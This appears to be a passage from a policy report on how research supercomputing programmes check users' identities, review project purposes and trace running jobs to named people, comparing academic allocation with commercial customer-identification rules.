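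A person can therefore get a higher level of identity assurance from a private company in one session than most universities report for their own professors. The app cannot confirm that the person works at a university, so CSC still needs the university login for that. The passport must also have a readable chip, and the other two options are of little use to a researcher with no Finnish bank account or phone contract.

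MyAccessID does not currently support people from companies or other organisations that have no identity provider. It suggests that sites run an identity provider of last resort, as Bristol does, or e-mail the user a login link. A link proves only that someone controls a mailbox, which falls well short of medium assurance. Start-ups may use Isambard-AI, so these exceptions apply to some of the customers that a commercial provider would want to check most closely.

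### Britain and Australia are still preparing

Isambard-AI and Dawn both use MyAccessID, but they do not necessarily know each user's level of identity proofing. *Exploring the governance requirements for enabling UK DRIs to adopt MyAccessID* (Tom, Izzeldin and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the service as authenticating a researcher's university e-mail address. At Bristol, the supervisor's invitation is further evidence that someone on the project knows the researcher, but not that anyone has checked their identity documents. Tom and colleagues are also studying "identity connectors" for users from government, business and research institutes.

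In February 2026, the UK federation's *Invitation for collaboration on the REFEDS Assurance Framework* advised universities to search their login records for services likely to need assurance information soon. The services it lists include MyAccessID, EGI, CERN and SAFE, the account system run by Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. The federation acknowledged that the staff who run a university's login service may not know what their colleagues use it for. The need for such a search suggests that regular use of proofing levels in Britain is some way off.

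Australia is at a similar stage. The national federation, AAF, is working with the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI), which runs the Gadi supercomputer, to find out what level of assurance the federation can provide now and what researchers would have to do to meet higher levels (AAF, 2025). AAF presents the work as protection against cyberattacks and foreign interference, a purpose close to that of the American proposal.

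The federations themselves may eventually require assurance information. SAFIRE (2025), the South African federation, expects to make it mandatory for all its identity providers in a future update. A draft roadmap from GÉANT would have every identity provider in eduGAIN state by the end of 2026 that it meets the framework's general conditions, although the people drafting it have discussed moving this to 2027. The roadmap sets no date for a minimum proofing level. One drafter suggests starting with "low", at which people state their own identity. That level wouldn't satisfy a customer identification rule, even if every identity provider sent it.

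### Checking identity in person in Japan

Japan's High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI), which shares the computers of universities and research institutes, checks applicants' identities itself. Ishii, Sakane and Aida describe the procedure in *A study of identity verification methods using identification documents on electronic media*. HPCI establishes the applicant's employer or university when it selects the project. The applicant then visits a nearby participating centre, or joins a video call, and shows a photo card issued by that organisation. HPCI also accepts a certificate without a photograph if the name matches a government document that has one. It does not accept business cards or building passes.

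On a video call, staff ask the applicant about the application and add some unpredictable questions that would be hard to answer mechanically. They then capture the applicant's face and the card's photograph side by side in one image, at about the same size. The centre keeps this image, a copy of the card and a note of the result so that it can trace the person later. HPCI introduced the video option in 2020 for the applicant responsible for a project (HPCI, 2021).

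The computing system holds evidence that a European site would have to request from a university. HPCI rates its checks as roughly equal to level 2 of the US standards agency's identity guidelines, which REFEDS accepts for its "high" level of identity assurance. Accounts last a year, but under a "five-year rule" users can skip a repeat check if they keep using the system under the same name and affiliation.

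Even this system delegates part of the identity check. According to Kyoto University's *HPCI Face to Face Identity Vetting & HPCI User's Guide*, the project's representative or deputy collects copies of every member's identification and takes them to the centre or presents them by video. Centre staff therefore meet one person and may see only photocopies for the rest of the team. That is still more than Bristol or LUMI normally receives, but for ordinary members the face-to-face check depends on the honesty and care of the colleague who collects the copies.

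### Government electronic identity

Universities could use national electronic identity schemes to check people's identities without requiring an office visit. REFEDS already lets a university rely on a check made by a suitable outside service if the person signs in to that service to prove the checked identity is theirs. For the "high" assurance level, that sign-in must use multi-factor authentication or something equally strong. WAYF suggested that Danish universities might reach this level by using MitID, Denmark's national scheme.

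Coverage is the main obstacle. Van Dijk and colleagues cite uptake of the national scheme at more than 90 percent in the Netherlands but about 22 percent in Germany. The EU network that lets one country's scheme work in another also has large gaps. In summer 2025, Ireland, Iceland and Hungary had no connections to it, and Norway and Finland had no outgoing ones. Without the network, each research service would have to register separately with every national scheme, which is impractical for most services. Dutch law restricts the social security number to government-related purposes, and the Dutch scheme offers no other suitable identifier. Many people would also be surprised to have to use their tax login for work.

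The EU's planned digital wallet should remove some of these barriers, because it is meant for private as well as public services. Van Dijk and colleagues expected a first version by 2027 and noted that the rules for cross-border use were still unsettled. The wallet will not help with researchers outside the EU. In Britain, any role for GOV.UK One Login, the government's login service, is exploratory, according to MyAccessID.

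A government identity also doesn't show where a person works, and academic access depends on that. It is best used to confirm who the person is, as a supplement to the university's confirmation of their affiliation.

### The proposal's required fields

Even a perfect assurance value would not give a site all the details listed in the Commerce proposal. The text reproduced by AGORA lists what a provider must obtain from a foreign customer before opening an account. The table applies that list to a typical university user of a free allocation. Its entries for the home institution assume ordinary personnel or student records.

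| Required field | What a federated login carries | What the home institution usually holds | What nobody collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full legal name | A name, which may be only a display name | Legal name | Nothing missing |
| Street address and places of use | No address | Home or work address | A list of the places from which the researcher will use the machine |
| Means and source of payment | Nothing | Salary or fee details, unrelated to the computing time | Payment details, since the time is free |
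| E-mail address | Yes | Yes | Nothing missing |
| Telephone number | No | Usually | Nothing missing |
| IP addresses, with time of each access | Not among the listed details, though the proxy and site can log connections | Its own sign-in logs | A single record that joins the separate logs |
| Beneficial owners | Nothing | Records of who runs the institution | Owners of a company user, unless the site or allocator asks |

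E-mail is the only field that a login reliably fills. The name field is slightly less reliable because an identity provider can satisfy MyAccessID with a display name, which may be a nickname or a shortened form. The site could easily ask the user for a legal name, address and telephone number on the registration page. The answers would be unverified, but the site could send them to the university for confirmation.

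An IP address identifies a device's connection to the internet. The site can record the address from which a user connects, while the university can record the one from which the user enters the password. An investigator may need both, but the proposal's purpose in requesting these addresses is to help confirm that the foreign customer still controls the account. The site's own logs would largely serve that purpose.

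Payment is the field least suited to free computing. The proposal accepts a "customer identifier" or "transaction identifier" among the payment details, so an operator might enter the project number, but that wouldn't show who is paying. The nearest substitute is the name of the body that granted the allocation.

Beneficial ownership matters only when the customer is an organisation, because an individual researcher has no owners. A public university normally has no one with a 25 percent stake, although a regulator could argue that its head exercises substantial control. A start-up does have owners who may need to be checked, and a researcher's login does not identify them.

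### Would a bank be allowed to rely on this?

Under the US customer identification rule for banks, 31 CFR 1020.220, a bank can also rely on identity checks made by another financial institution, but only if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must be subject to anti-money-laundering rules and supervised by a federal financial regulator. It must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it runs its anti-money-laundering programme and will carry out the agreed checks. If these conditions are met, the bank is not held responsible for the other institution's mistakes.

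A university fails the supervision test because it isn't a financial institution and no regulator inspects how its card office checks passports. The rule could be adapted to require an equivalent supervisor, but the federations don't yet fill that role. They set technical and organisational rules, while institutions declare their own assurance levels. GÉANT's 2026 report found that only 44.6 percent of the identity providers and services in eduGAIN had listed a security contact.

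The contract test is closer to being met. A university normally joins its national federation through an agreement with the federation's operator. That agreement includes no direct promise about identity checks to the host of a supercomputer in another country. Bristol's access terms go further by making the user's university directly liable to the host for the user's actions. This gives the university a strong reason to be careful, but under these terms it does not certify that anyone inspected the user's passport. Adding an annual certificate to such an agreement would be a modest change.

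A site could explain to an auditor why it relied on a home institution's identity check if it required medium identity assurance under version 2.0 of the REFEDS Assurance Framework, recorded the value at each login and refused accounts without it. It could not justify accepting every eduGAIN login, because some may belong to people who stated their own identity.

Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, requires a firm that relies on another party's identity check to obtain the key identity information immediately and be able to get copies of the supporting documents without delay. The firm relying on the check remains ultimately responsible for it. A university that meets the medium assurance level may have no copies to supply, but HPCI does have them, at least for the people its centres examine.

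A federation agreement alone would therefore not pass the bank test. The Commerce proposal does not impose that test on cloud providers, so a site could still argue that a university's statement is enough. CSC would have the strongest case for relying on someone else's check when users verify themselves through a Finnish bank, because the bank already had to identify them under its own KYC rules.

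## How projects and their members are vetted

Academic applicants have to prove who they are and explain in writing what they plan to do with a supercomputer. How closely the explanation is reviewed depends mainly on how much computing the applicant wants. The table lists the main application routes that the American, British and European programmes offered in 2025 and 2026.

| Route | Application or size of award | Who assesses it | Usual time |
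|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Abstract | Computing sites | Often within a day |
| ACCESS Discover | One page | Computing sites | Often within a day |
| ACCESS Accelerate | Three to five pages | Panel members and sites | Within two weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | Ten pages | Full panel and sites | Two rounds a year |
| NAIRR start-up | Online form, optional page | Not specified | Within two weeks |
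| NAIRR full request | Three pages | At least two peer reviewers | Six to eight weeks |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours | One official | About a month |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours | One official | Two weeks at most |
| UK AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | Other applicants | Five weeks or more |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | Technical staff | Two working days |
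| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | Technical staff | Four working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours | Industry innovation group | Two weeks after cut-off |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | AI and technical experts | A month after cut-off |

### What reviewers judge

The leader of an ACCESS project must be a US-based researcher or educator, at least at graduate-student level, and use an e-mail address from their own institution. ACCESS accepts any field of study. Companies can apply if they intend to publish the work, and they go through extra screening to confirm this. Retired and self-employed scholars can no longer lead or join projects, following a July 2025 NSF notice.

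Four criteria apply at every tier, and none concerns misuse: the methods, the research plan, the efficient use of the machine, and the fit between the request and any grant that supports it. If a funder has already reviewed the science, ACCESS doesn't review it again. Deems (2026), in *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education*, tells applicants that such programmes "are not re-reviewing your funded research activities". Skipping the second review saves experts from repeating work, but it also means that any ethical scrutiny depends on what the funder asked, perhaps years before anyone planned the computation.

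At the three lower tiers, successful applicants receive credits and exchange them for time on a particular machine. The computing site can approve, change or decline each exchange, and normally considers whether the work suits the machine and whether there is room. ACCESS's list of grounds for refusal is open-ended, so a site could probably turn away a project that worried its staff, but nobody asks staff to look for worrying projects.

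The NAIRR pilot is stricter about location. According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), everyone on a project, including students, must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Start-up projects get up to three months on one system, and full projects up to a year. Reviewers of full requests consider the project's fit with the pilot's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility and need for the resources, as well as the team's experience and the estimate of computing time.

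The estimate takes up about one of the three pages. Michael and Middelkoop give an example they rate as excellent, in which a team requests 50,000 GPU hours for 200 training runs and breaks the total down by task. They compare checking a weaker estimate to "grading a math problem". An applicant can therefore fail because of wrong arithmetic. No criterion covers what others might do with the finished model.

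In Britain, UKRI handles small requests for computing time quickly through its Gateway route. The route, described in UKRI's notice *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, is open to researchers from universities, companies and other organisations. A member of the delivery team, which UKRI runs with the business and science department, gives each application a "light touch review". The reviewer considers how novel the use of AI is, what the project will produce and how it supports government priorities. If there is not enough computing time for all the good applications, UKRI draws lots among them, with priority for first-time users.

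Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized businesses. The assessor checks that the project is in scope and would benefit from the machine. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* notice for this route also includes a compliance question, discussed below.

Applicants for large British allocations review each other's proposals. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered up to 8 million GPU hours. Academic project leads had to be employed at lecturer level or equivalent. Every applicant agreed to review up to five other proposals, and UKRI automatically rejected the proposal of anyone who missed the review deadline. It divided the reviewers into pools so that no applicant's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal. UKRI could again use a lottery to decide which of the competitive applications received time.

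Small European requests from companies also get quick decisions. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the Playground route for companies new to supercomputing, which has a brief application and a check of eligibility and technical fit, with no competition. Fast Lane works similarly for companies with some experience. According to the National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), reviewers of Large Scale requests judge innovation and impact, and reviewers of scientific requests also judge excellence and the quality of the plan. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists 44 countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Tunisia, whose organisations can apply for time on the older machines.

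### Questions about ethics and security

A few programmes ask about ethics, security or permitted uses. The table gives the most relevant wording. It includes two older calls: the UK's Innovator route, which UKRI (2025) offered for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours until January 2026, and a European AI call from 2024.

| Programme | Wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| UK Rapid Access | "Have any concerns been raised regarding the project compliance information?" | One of three criteria, with no stated penalty |
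| UK Innovator | Has the project "identified and evaluated the relevant ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations"? | Affects the ranking |
| UK AI open access | "Ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", and how to manage them | Affects the ranking |
| NAIRR's first call | Teams should identify "any restrictions that might apply to the project", such as export-controlled code | Helps match the project to a machine |
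| EuroHPC's 2024 AI call | The applicant "commits to not use the project results for military purposes" | A promise that reviewers do not score |
| ACCESS's terms of use | No use for "any unlawful purpose" | Possible loss of access |

The two British ethics criteria come closest to misuse screening, because an applicant can lose the award over a poor answer. But "ethical or responsible research" is so broad that an applicant could write a good answer about patient privacy or biased data without considering whether the model would help someone make a weapon. UKRI also combines this answer with those on novelty and need, so an otherwise strong project might win the award despite a weak ethics answer. The criterion also applied only to requests of at least 50,000 GPU hours.

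British applicants also give details about "trusted research", UKRI's term for managing the security risks of international collaboration. Assessors don't score these details on the Gateway and open access routes. Rapid Access does take compliance into account, but its published criteria don't cover who might raise a concern or what would count as one. There is also less time to raise one, because the maximum time between application and access, which UKRI (2025) set at two months in November 2025, is now two weeks.

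In its call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot asked about restrictions under "Support Needs", next to questions about help from technical staff, because some machines cannot legally or safely hold controlled code or health records. A researcher who doesn't realise that a restriction applies will leave the answer blank. The call also gave preference to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but that preference provided no test for proposals on other topics.

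European rules rely mostly on promises and exclusions. The military pledge comes from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024). Under that call, two independent experts scored each proposal out of five on three criteria, none of them about ethics. For companies that pay for computing time, EuroHPC JU (2021) allowed only civilian uses and excluded people and countries under an EU embargo. The current scientific call, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), describes its focus as "ethical" AI, but its three criteria are still excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Individual centres can add their own limits on who is eligible, according to Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects*.

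### The principal investigator's duty to vet members

Reviewers can assess only the people named in the application. Under ACCESS, the principal investigator has to vet everyone who joins the project, including after approval.

ACCESS holds the investigator responsible for each member's identity and eligibility but doesn't define proper vetting. The investigator must also ensure that members follow the rules and immediately remove anyone who loses authorisation. The allocation policy bars collaborators who appear on any of five government lists. A careful professor might call a new collaborator by video, look them up in their university's directory and search the lists for both the person and their employer, while a careless one might just add the account. ACCESS's rules don't require either professor to record the checks or submit evidence, so an outsider couldn't tell which of them had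 vetted the collaborator.

ACCESS itself checks that each user's e-mail address matches their stated organisation, and a single mismatch blocks all new requests from the project. It also closes the accounts of people whose affiliations break the rules. These controls would catch an obvious outsider, but they wouldn't show whether the professor had ever spoken to the person behind the account.

Besides the investigator, co-investigators can add people to a project, as can an "allocation manager", a project member with permission to handle requests. Graduate students can lead projects at the two lowest tiers if their adviser is a co-investigator. A doctoral student may therefore have to decide whether a collaborator abroad falls under a federal prohibition, a question on which many professors would want a lawyer's advice.

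The investigator also has a conflict of interest, because turning someone away can mean losing a useful member of the team. A bank's compliance officer doesn't depend on customers in this way. But the investigator has more to lose from a bad decision, since a suspension could stop the whole group's research. Employment rules strengthen this incentive to vet people carefully. EuroHPC's 2024 AI call required the investigator's contract to last at least three months beyond the allocation, so that the person responsible would still be there when the project ended.

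A full NAIRR request lists every team member, including students, with their title, affiliation and role. Some federal facilities also need to know each person's citizenship. British applicants likewise name everyone who will use the machine. Reviewers can then notice when a team doesn't fit its project, as when a materials study has no materials scientist, but they can't assess people who join later.

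### A request to train a biological model

Suppose a biologist wants to train a small model on protein sequences to predict which mutations make an industrial enzyme more stable. The work needs a few thousand GPU hours. Most such projects are harmless and useful, but the risk depends largely on details such as which organisms the sequences come from, what else the model can predict and who can download it.

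The biologist would apply through ACCESS Explore with a title, keywords, a CV and a three- or four-sentence overview of the goals, the planned use of the machine and the software. Staff at the computing site would see an ordinary protein project that suits their GPUs. They probably wouldn't learn whether the training data included viruses that infect people, because nothing in the form prompts the applicant to mention it and the biologist could innocently leave it out.

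A full NAIRR request would reveal more, since applicants have to describe their models, datasets and plans for publication. A reviewer with the right background might notice a worrying dataset, but another might be an expert in GPU performance who knows little biology. The published criteria also don't cover what a reviewer should do about such a dataset.

The NAIRR pilot expects teams to publish their results, which keeps secret commercial work off public machines. But this openness could make matters worse if a model could help someone cause harm, because publishing it would put it in more hands. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page, teams should make their products public "to the extent possible". That wording leaves room to withhold a dangerous model, but the team that built it would make the decision.

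In Britain, the project would fit the Gateway route. Its subject would count in its favour, because life sciences is among the sectors the government wants to support. The assessor wouldn't score its ethics. A much larger version could have entered the open access call, where engineering biology was a priority area. Other applicants, who might have known nothing about biosecurity, would then have scored the biologist's account of the ethical issues.

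British funders expect someone to have considered misuse before this point. UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* makes researchers, their organisations and the wider research community responsible for reducing the potential for harm, including when they decide whether to go ahead. Researchers should plan how to comply with biosecurity law while the project is still a concept. But university biosafety committees mostly oversee laboratory work with living material, and they may never see a project that exists only on a computer. A reviewer of computing requests could still reasonably assume that the university has dealt with the risk of misuse.

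The biological example also shows a weakness in linking scrutiny to size, because a small model trained on sensitive data can be more worrying than a huge one trained on photographs of galaxies. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The allocation programmes make no such distinction, so the enzyme project gets the light review meant for small jobs.

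### When the work changes after approval

Four months later, a student on the project might retrain the model on sequences from a dangerous virus. ACCESS allows only work consistent with the goals in the approved request. The retraining would break this rule if the abstract mentioned only industrial enzymes, but it might be allowed if the abstract described the work as "machine learning for protein design".

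ACCESS has procedures for adding users, moving to another machine, getting more time and extending a deadline, but it doesn't list one for approving a new research aim. The investigator is supposed to know what collaborators are doing and is the person most likely to notice a change in aim, but the first formal report may come much later. Projects at the three lower tiers receive up to half of their possible credits at the start and must submit a progress report to get the rest. A project that needs only the first half can finish without submitting a progress report. The final report must mention significant departures from the plan, but by then any model the project built already exists. Both reports rely on the investigator's own account.

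NAIRR asks for updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, followed by a three-page final report. EuroHPC's 2024 call required a final report within three months of the project's end, and groups that didn't submit one risked disqualification from future calls. An investigator could use these reports to disclose a change in the project, but one who wanted to hide it could describe only the original enzyme work.

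Britain has tried releasing computing time in stages. Innovator projects that had not previously used a smaller award began with a one-month assessment period, and UKRI held back the full award until the team had shown that its plans were feasible and could scale up. UKRI gave using at least 10,000 GPU hours as an example of suitable evidence. That shows the team can keep the processors busy, but not what it is running on them. UKRI could also use the assessment period to check that the work still matches the proposal.

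UKRI could also review a project's purpose when its team asks for extra time. Gateway and Rapid Access teams that have used more than 90 percent of their hours can ask for another 50 percent. UKRI then reassesses whether the award complies with the law on public subsidies, but the published policy doesn't mention reviewing the project's purpose again.

### Proposals for an ethics review

American policymakers considered adding such a review before the NAIRR pilot began. Congress provided for a task force in 2020, chaired jointly by the White House science office and the NSF. In its final report in January 2023, the task force recommended that NAIRR's operator work with an ethics advisory board on ways to evaluate proposed research and resources for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also called for regular ethics training for users. The proposal would have made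 ethics part of the allocation process, but it focused on people's rights rather than on weapons or cyberattacks.

Stanford University had already tried something similar with research grants. Its Ethics and Society Review required researchers who won grants from the university's AI institute to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes, and the institute released the money only after the review was complete. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

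Those results are encouraging for a process that could have become a formality, but they are researchers' own opinions of a review that controlled their funding, and they don't show that it prevented any harm. The method would transfer well to computing time, because an allocator can withhold hours as easily as a funder can withhold money. The main difficulty would be speed. ACCESS handles a typical request in less than a day, so having a panel discuss every request would make the programme much slower.

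Since then, Britain seems to have gone further than the United States in scoring proposals on ethics. UKRI made ethics a scored criterion in two calls for larger projects, though it left the judgement to ordinary peer reviewers and fellow applicants instead of a specialist panel. None of the six NAIRR criteria that Michael and Middelkoop listed in September 2025 concerns ethics. The main recent change at ACCESS tightened the rules on affiliations and e-mail addresses, which affects who can take part but not how their research is reviewed.

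### Merit review compared with a commercial sign-up

An academic applicant has to give a credible reason for using the machine, and somebody with relevant knowledge usually reads it. For the larger awards, an impostor would need to invent a convincing research plan, a suitable team and a sensible estimate of computing time, and get them past specialists. ACCESS and NAIRR also publish the investigator's name and the project's title and abstract, so colleagues can notice a project that looks wrong. Anyone who later looks into harmful use of an account can compare that use with the project's written statement of purpose, whereas a cloud company often has no comparable record for its customers.

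These advantages are much weaker for small awards. Deems reports that ACCESS approves 91 percent of projects, most of them in under 24 hours, and that preparing a request takes a little over half a day. The approval rate may be high partly because the programme tries to be welcoming, so applicants know what is expected. It also means that few people who write a plausible paragraph will be turned away. EuroHPC's Playground decides in two working days, which leaves little time to look into a company that the computing centre's staff don't know.

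Even a demanding panel can miss signs of misuse. ACCESS excludes reviewers from the applicant's own institution, as well as the applicant's former students, advisers and recent collaborators. This is necessary for a fair competition, but it removes the people most likely to know that an applicant has misrepresented their work. Reviewers also assume good faith. They look for weak methods and wasted computing time, and a competent team with a harmful aim could submit a proposal with neither. A commercial provider, by contrast, may have a verified payment method for the customer and a compliance department that can search sanctions lists.

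Merit review is therefore the better check on whether a stated purpose makes scientific sense, especially for large projects. It screens for misuse only if reviewers are asked to consider harm and have the authority to stop a project because of it. For most small requests, the academic system's advantage over a commercial sign-up is that it identifies the applicant's university or company and a named person to hold responsible.

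## Linking a running job to a named person

The checks on identity and purpose happen before a researcher's first job starts. If a job later attacks another network, the computing site has to trace a process on one of its machines to the person who started it. On Isambard-AI this should take only a few lookups, because each user has their own account. On a grid, the site may be able to trace the job only to a collaboration with thousands of members.

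### From login to job on Isambard-AI

BriCS, which runs Isambard-AI, keeps its register of projects and users in Waldur, a program developed in Estonia. Williams and Alam explain in their 2024 presentation, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, that each project has a unique number, a principal investigator, start and end dates, a computing allowance, a description and a list of users. The register also gives each user a role, which determines whether they can invite other people.

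*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how the register controls each connection. Suppose the doctoral student from the first section wants to use SSH, the standard way to type commands on a remote computer. The student has two matching cryptographic keys, one private and one public. A small program on their laptop sends the public key to Bristol's access service and opens a login page. The student signs in through MyAccessID, and Waldur confirms which active projects they belong to. A certificate authority, a service that vouches for keys, then signs the public key. The resulting certificate lists the Linux accounts the student may use. It soon expires, and the student then has to sign in again to get a new one.

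With a valid certificate, the student can connect to a login node through a jump host, a locked-down relay between the internet and the supercomputer. From the login node, the student can submit a job to Slurm.

BriCS creates a separate Linux account for each person on each project. A student on two projects has two accounts, so the account name on a job identifies both the person and the project. About 2,000 people on 900 projects had used AIRRPortal by February 2026 (Alam, 2026, *AIRRPORT*), so individual accounts are practical for a national service.

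To trace a job, an investigator would read this table from the bottom up.

| Component | What it links | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| University's identity provider | Person and university login | Sign-ins, backed by staff or student records |
| MyAccessID | University login and a persistent identifier | Registered accounts and linked identities |
| Waldur | Identifier, project and Linux account | Members, roles and project dates |
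| Certificate authority | Linux accounts and a key | Signed certificate with an expiry time |
| Jump host and login node | Connection and Linux account | Connection logs |
| Slurm | Linux account and job | Account, project and running times |

BriCS can do most of the work of linking a job to a person itself, but it needs the university to confirm who owns the login. Alam and colleagues explain that BriCS deliberately holds no passwords for university users. *AARC Handbook* (Short and Chambers, 2026) lists central logging among the benefits of the design that MyAccessID follows, but a login proxy records sign-ins, not the jobs that come afterwards.

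The site also has to protect its logs from intruders. *Detection 1 Logging and Traceability* (Crooks, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who guesses a weak password and then truncates the machine's logs to hide their tracks. In Bristol, programs copy selected logs to another system, so deleting the log on a login node would not delete the copy. The university's central IT service, which is separate from the Isambard team, manages these programs, and a security company, NCC Group, monitors the logs around the clock.

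### Where the link can break

A certificate proves that someone holds the right private key, but not that this person is the student. If the student gives the key to a colleague, or a thief copies it, the jobs still run under the student's name. Because the certificate expires soon, this can't continue for long without a new login.

Once Slurm has accepted a job, it runs under the student's Linux account even if the certificate expires and the student closes the laptop. The account name identifies the student, but an investigator who suspects a stolen key must also compare the submission time with the connection logs to find out which connection was used to submit the job. The answer may be unclear if two sessions were open at once.

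When a project ends, BriCS revokes access and removes the principal investigator and members from the list of authorised users. They can then no longer get new certificates, but someone investigating a job six months later needs to know who was on the list when it ran. Alam and colleagues do not state how long BriCS keeps old membership records or logs. BriCS probably keeps some history, because they describe the site's logging as auditable and say that the bodies that control the computing time can request audits.

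### Pilot jobs on a grid

On a grid, the collaboration usually sends a computing centre a pilot job rather than a physicist's own job. The pilot is a placeholder that starts first and then fetches a user's work, so the collaboration can decide at the last moment whose work to run. *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025) describes how the American particle physics laboratory uses a system called GlideinWMS to submit pilots to grid sites.

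Brillault (2017), in *Traceability Model & Pilot workflow*, sets out who logs each step:

1. The site receives a pilot with the collaboration's credential. It logs the collaboration, the time, the machine and where the pilot came from.
2. The pilot fetches a user's job, and the collaboration logs this.
3. The pilot runs the job in a container, which keeps the job away from the pilot's own files and processes.
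4. The pilot deletes the user's working files, and the collaboration logs this too. The pilot may then fetch another job.

If a pilot runs work for three physicists in turn on a site's hardware, the site may have only one entry covering all three. The collaboration keeps their names in its own database, possibly in another country.

File ownership records may also fail to identify the user. The storage service can record who owns each file if the pilot gives each job its user's credential. If the pilot writes all the files itself, the site can identify only the collaboration as their owner, and the collaboration must log which user each file belongs to. This matters because files often remain after a job has finished.

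The original plan was for sites to know every user. Gordon (2007), in *Pilot Jobs + glexec*, reported a draft policy for the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) that required a program called glexec to switch each job from a generic pilot identity to that of its own user. By 2019, none of the four large LHC experiments used this method, according to notes from a Joint Security Policy Group Workshop, although the policy still required it. Newer Linux features could keep users' jobs apart without giving each user a local account, which removed one of the main reasons for the switch.

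A WLCG working group therefore proposed dividing the task. Under the model Brillault (2016) presented, the site identifies only the collaboration, and the collaboration identifies the user and their program. WLCG's management approved recommendations along these lines in 2019. WLCG notes that a site that can't wait for an answer can still suspend the whole collaboration as a last resort, but this would also stop everyone else's work.

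### Can the collaborations find the user?

In 2016, the working group asked the four experiments to test whether they could find the jobs, users and programs that matched a machine's network address and a limited time period. According to the WLCG minutes, ALICE picked a machine and a three-hour period at random and found ten jobs from three users, as well as where the users had submitted the jobs from and what the jobs ran. The search took about two hours for recent jobs, and ALICE kept its logs forever.

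The other experiments were less well prepared. ATLAS could search by machine, but only for periods of at least a day. LHCb had all the necessary data but kept its logs only for weeks, and the staff on duty had to look through jobs one by one. CMS had not run the test, but it was building a searchable record of all its jobs that it meant to keep permanently.

In 2017 the organisers ran a more realistic exercise, asking the collaborations to trace jobs. All replied, though with delays, mostly because of communication problems. But according to the WLCG minutes, the organisers couldn't verify that any collaboration had named the right job. An answer that nobody can check is weak evidence if the user denies running the job. The group planned to repeat the exercise and check the answers against traces left by the jobs themselves.

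Two exercises in 2019 were more discouraging. Brillault (2019), in *Traceability Update*, reports that a security challenge run by the grid federation EGI revealed wrong contacts, missing procedures and a collaboration that had not kept its logs for long enough. Some sites did not know how to investigate a malicious job. The challenge seems to have involved LHCb, and the self-test had already shown that LHCb's retention period was short. In a joint exercise with OSG, an American grid organisation, neither the sites nor the collaboration could identify the malicious jobs. Brillault concluded that self-assessment was not enough and suggested planting one malicious job with each collaboration.

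A later status report, WLCG's *Traceability and Isolation WG*, shows uneven progress. CMS said it met all the recommendations, while ALICE was waiting for new software that it expected by summer 2021. ATLAS isolated users' jobs, but those jobs still carried the pilot's credential. ATLAS had tried giving each pilot to a single user, which would have made the site's records much more useful, but stopped because this slowed job submission. LHCb had no definite plan.

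Some jobs bypass the collaboration's central system. In 2017, physicists in ALICE and ATLAS could still submit work directly at some centres. For these jobs, the site has enough information to name the user, but the collaboration may have no record of the job. An investigator therefore needs to know how a job was submitted before deciding whom to ask.

One possible improvement is for the pilot to send the site a record of whose job it is running. By 2017, HTCondor-CE, a common program for receiving grid jobs, could log information sent by a pilot. According to the WLCG minutes, the working group first estimated that sites needed only the start and stop of each job and a unique code for the user. With that code, a site could distinguish one physicist's jobs from another's without learning any names, and could quote the code when asking the collaboration for help. The method did not work at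 sites that used software other than HTCondor-CE.

### How long the logs last

EGI and WLCG have policies on traceability and on pilot jobs that serve several users. The versions in WLCG's *Security Contacts* date from November 2016 and bind all participants. An EGI (2024) meeting programme lists a review of the traceability policy. EGI also advises services to log who did what, when, on which system and from which network address.

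Research computing has no common retention period. WLCG policy long set it at 90 days. In 2023 Crooks reported that the policy was moving towards 180 days or more, because many incidents begin months before anyone notices them, and suggested aiming for 12 or 13 months. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2023), the national research computing body, requires at least 90 days. *Service Operations Security Policy Template* (Cornwall, Crooks and colleagues, 2022), a widely shared model policy, leaves the number of days blank for each infrastructure to fill in.

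A job can be traced to a person only while every record linking the two still exists. If a site keeps its pilot logs for a year but the collaboration deletes its job records after six weeks, then two months after a job runs, the site can still prove that the collaboration used the machine, but nobody can identify which member did.

Grids are also moving from the personal certificates assumed in their older policies to tokens, short pieces of data that grant specific permissions. GlideinWMS used to rely on one certificate to submit pilots, give users' jobs access to the collaboration's services and protect its own messages. *Addressing tokens dynamic generation, propagation, storage and renewal to secure the GlideinWMS* (Coimbra and Mambelli, 2025) describes a newer design that creates separate credentials, each with its own lifetime and valid only for the intended resource, so a stolen token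 can do less damage. But a token may not contain a user identity that a site can read, and WLCG (2021) listed as an open question whom security teams should ask in such cases.

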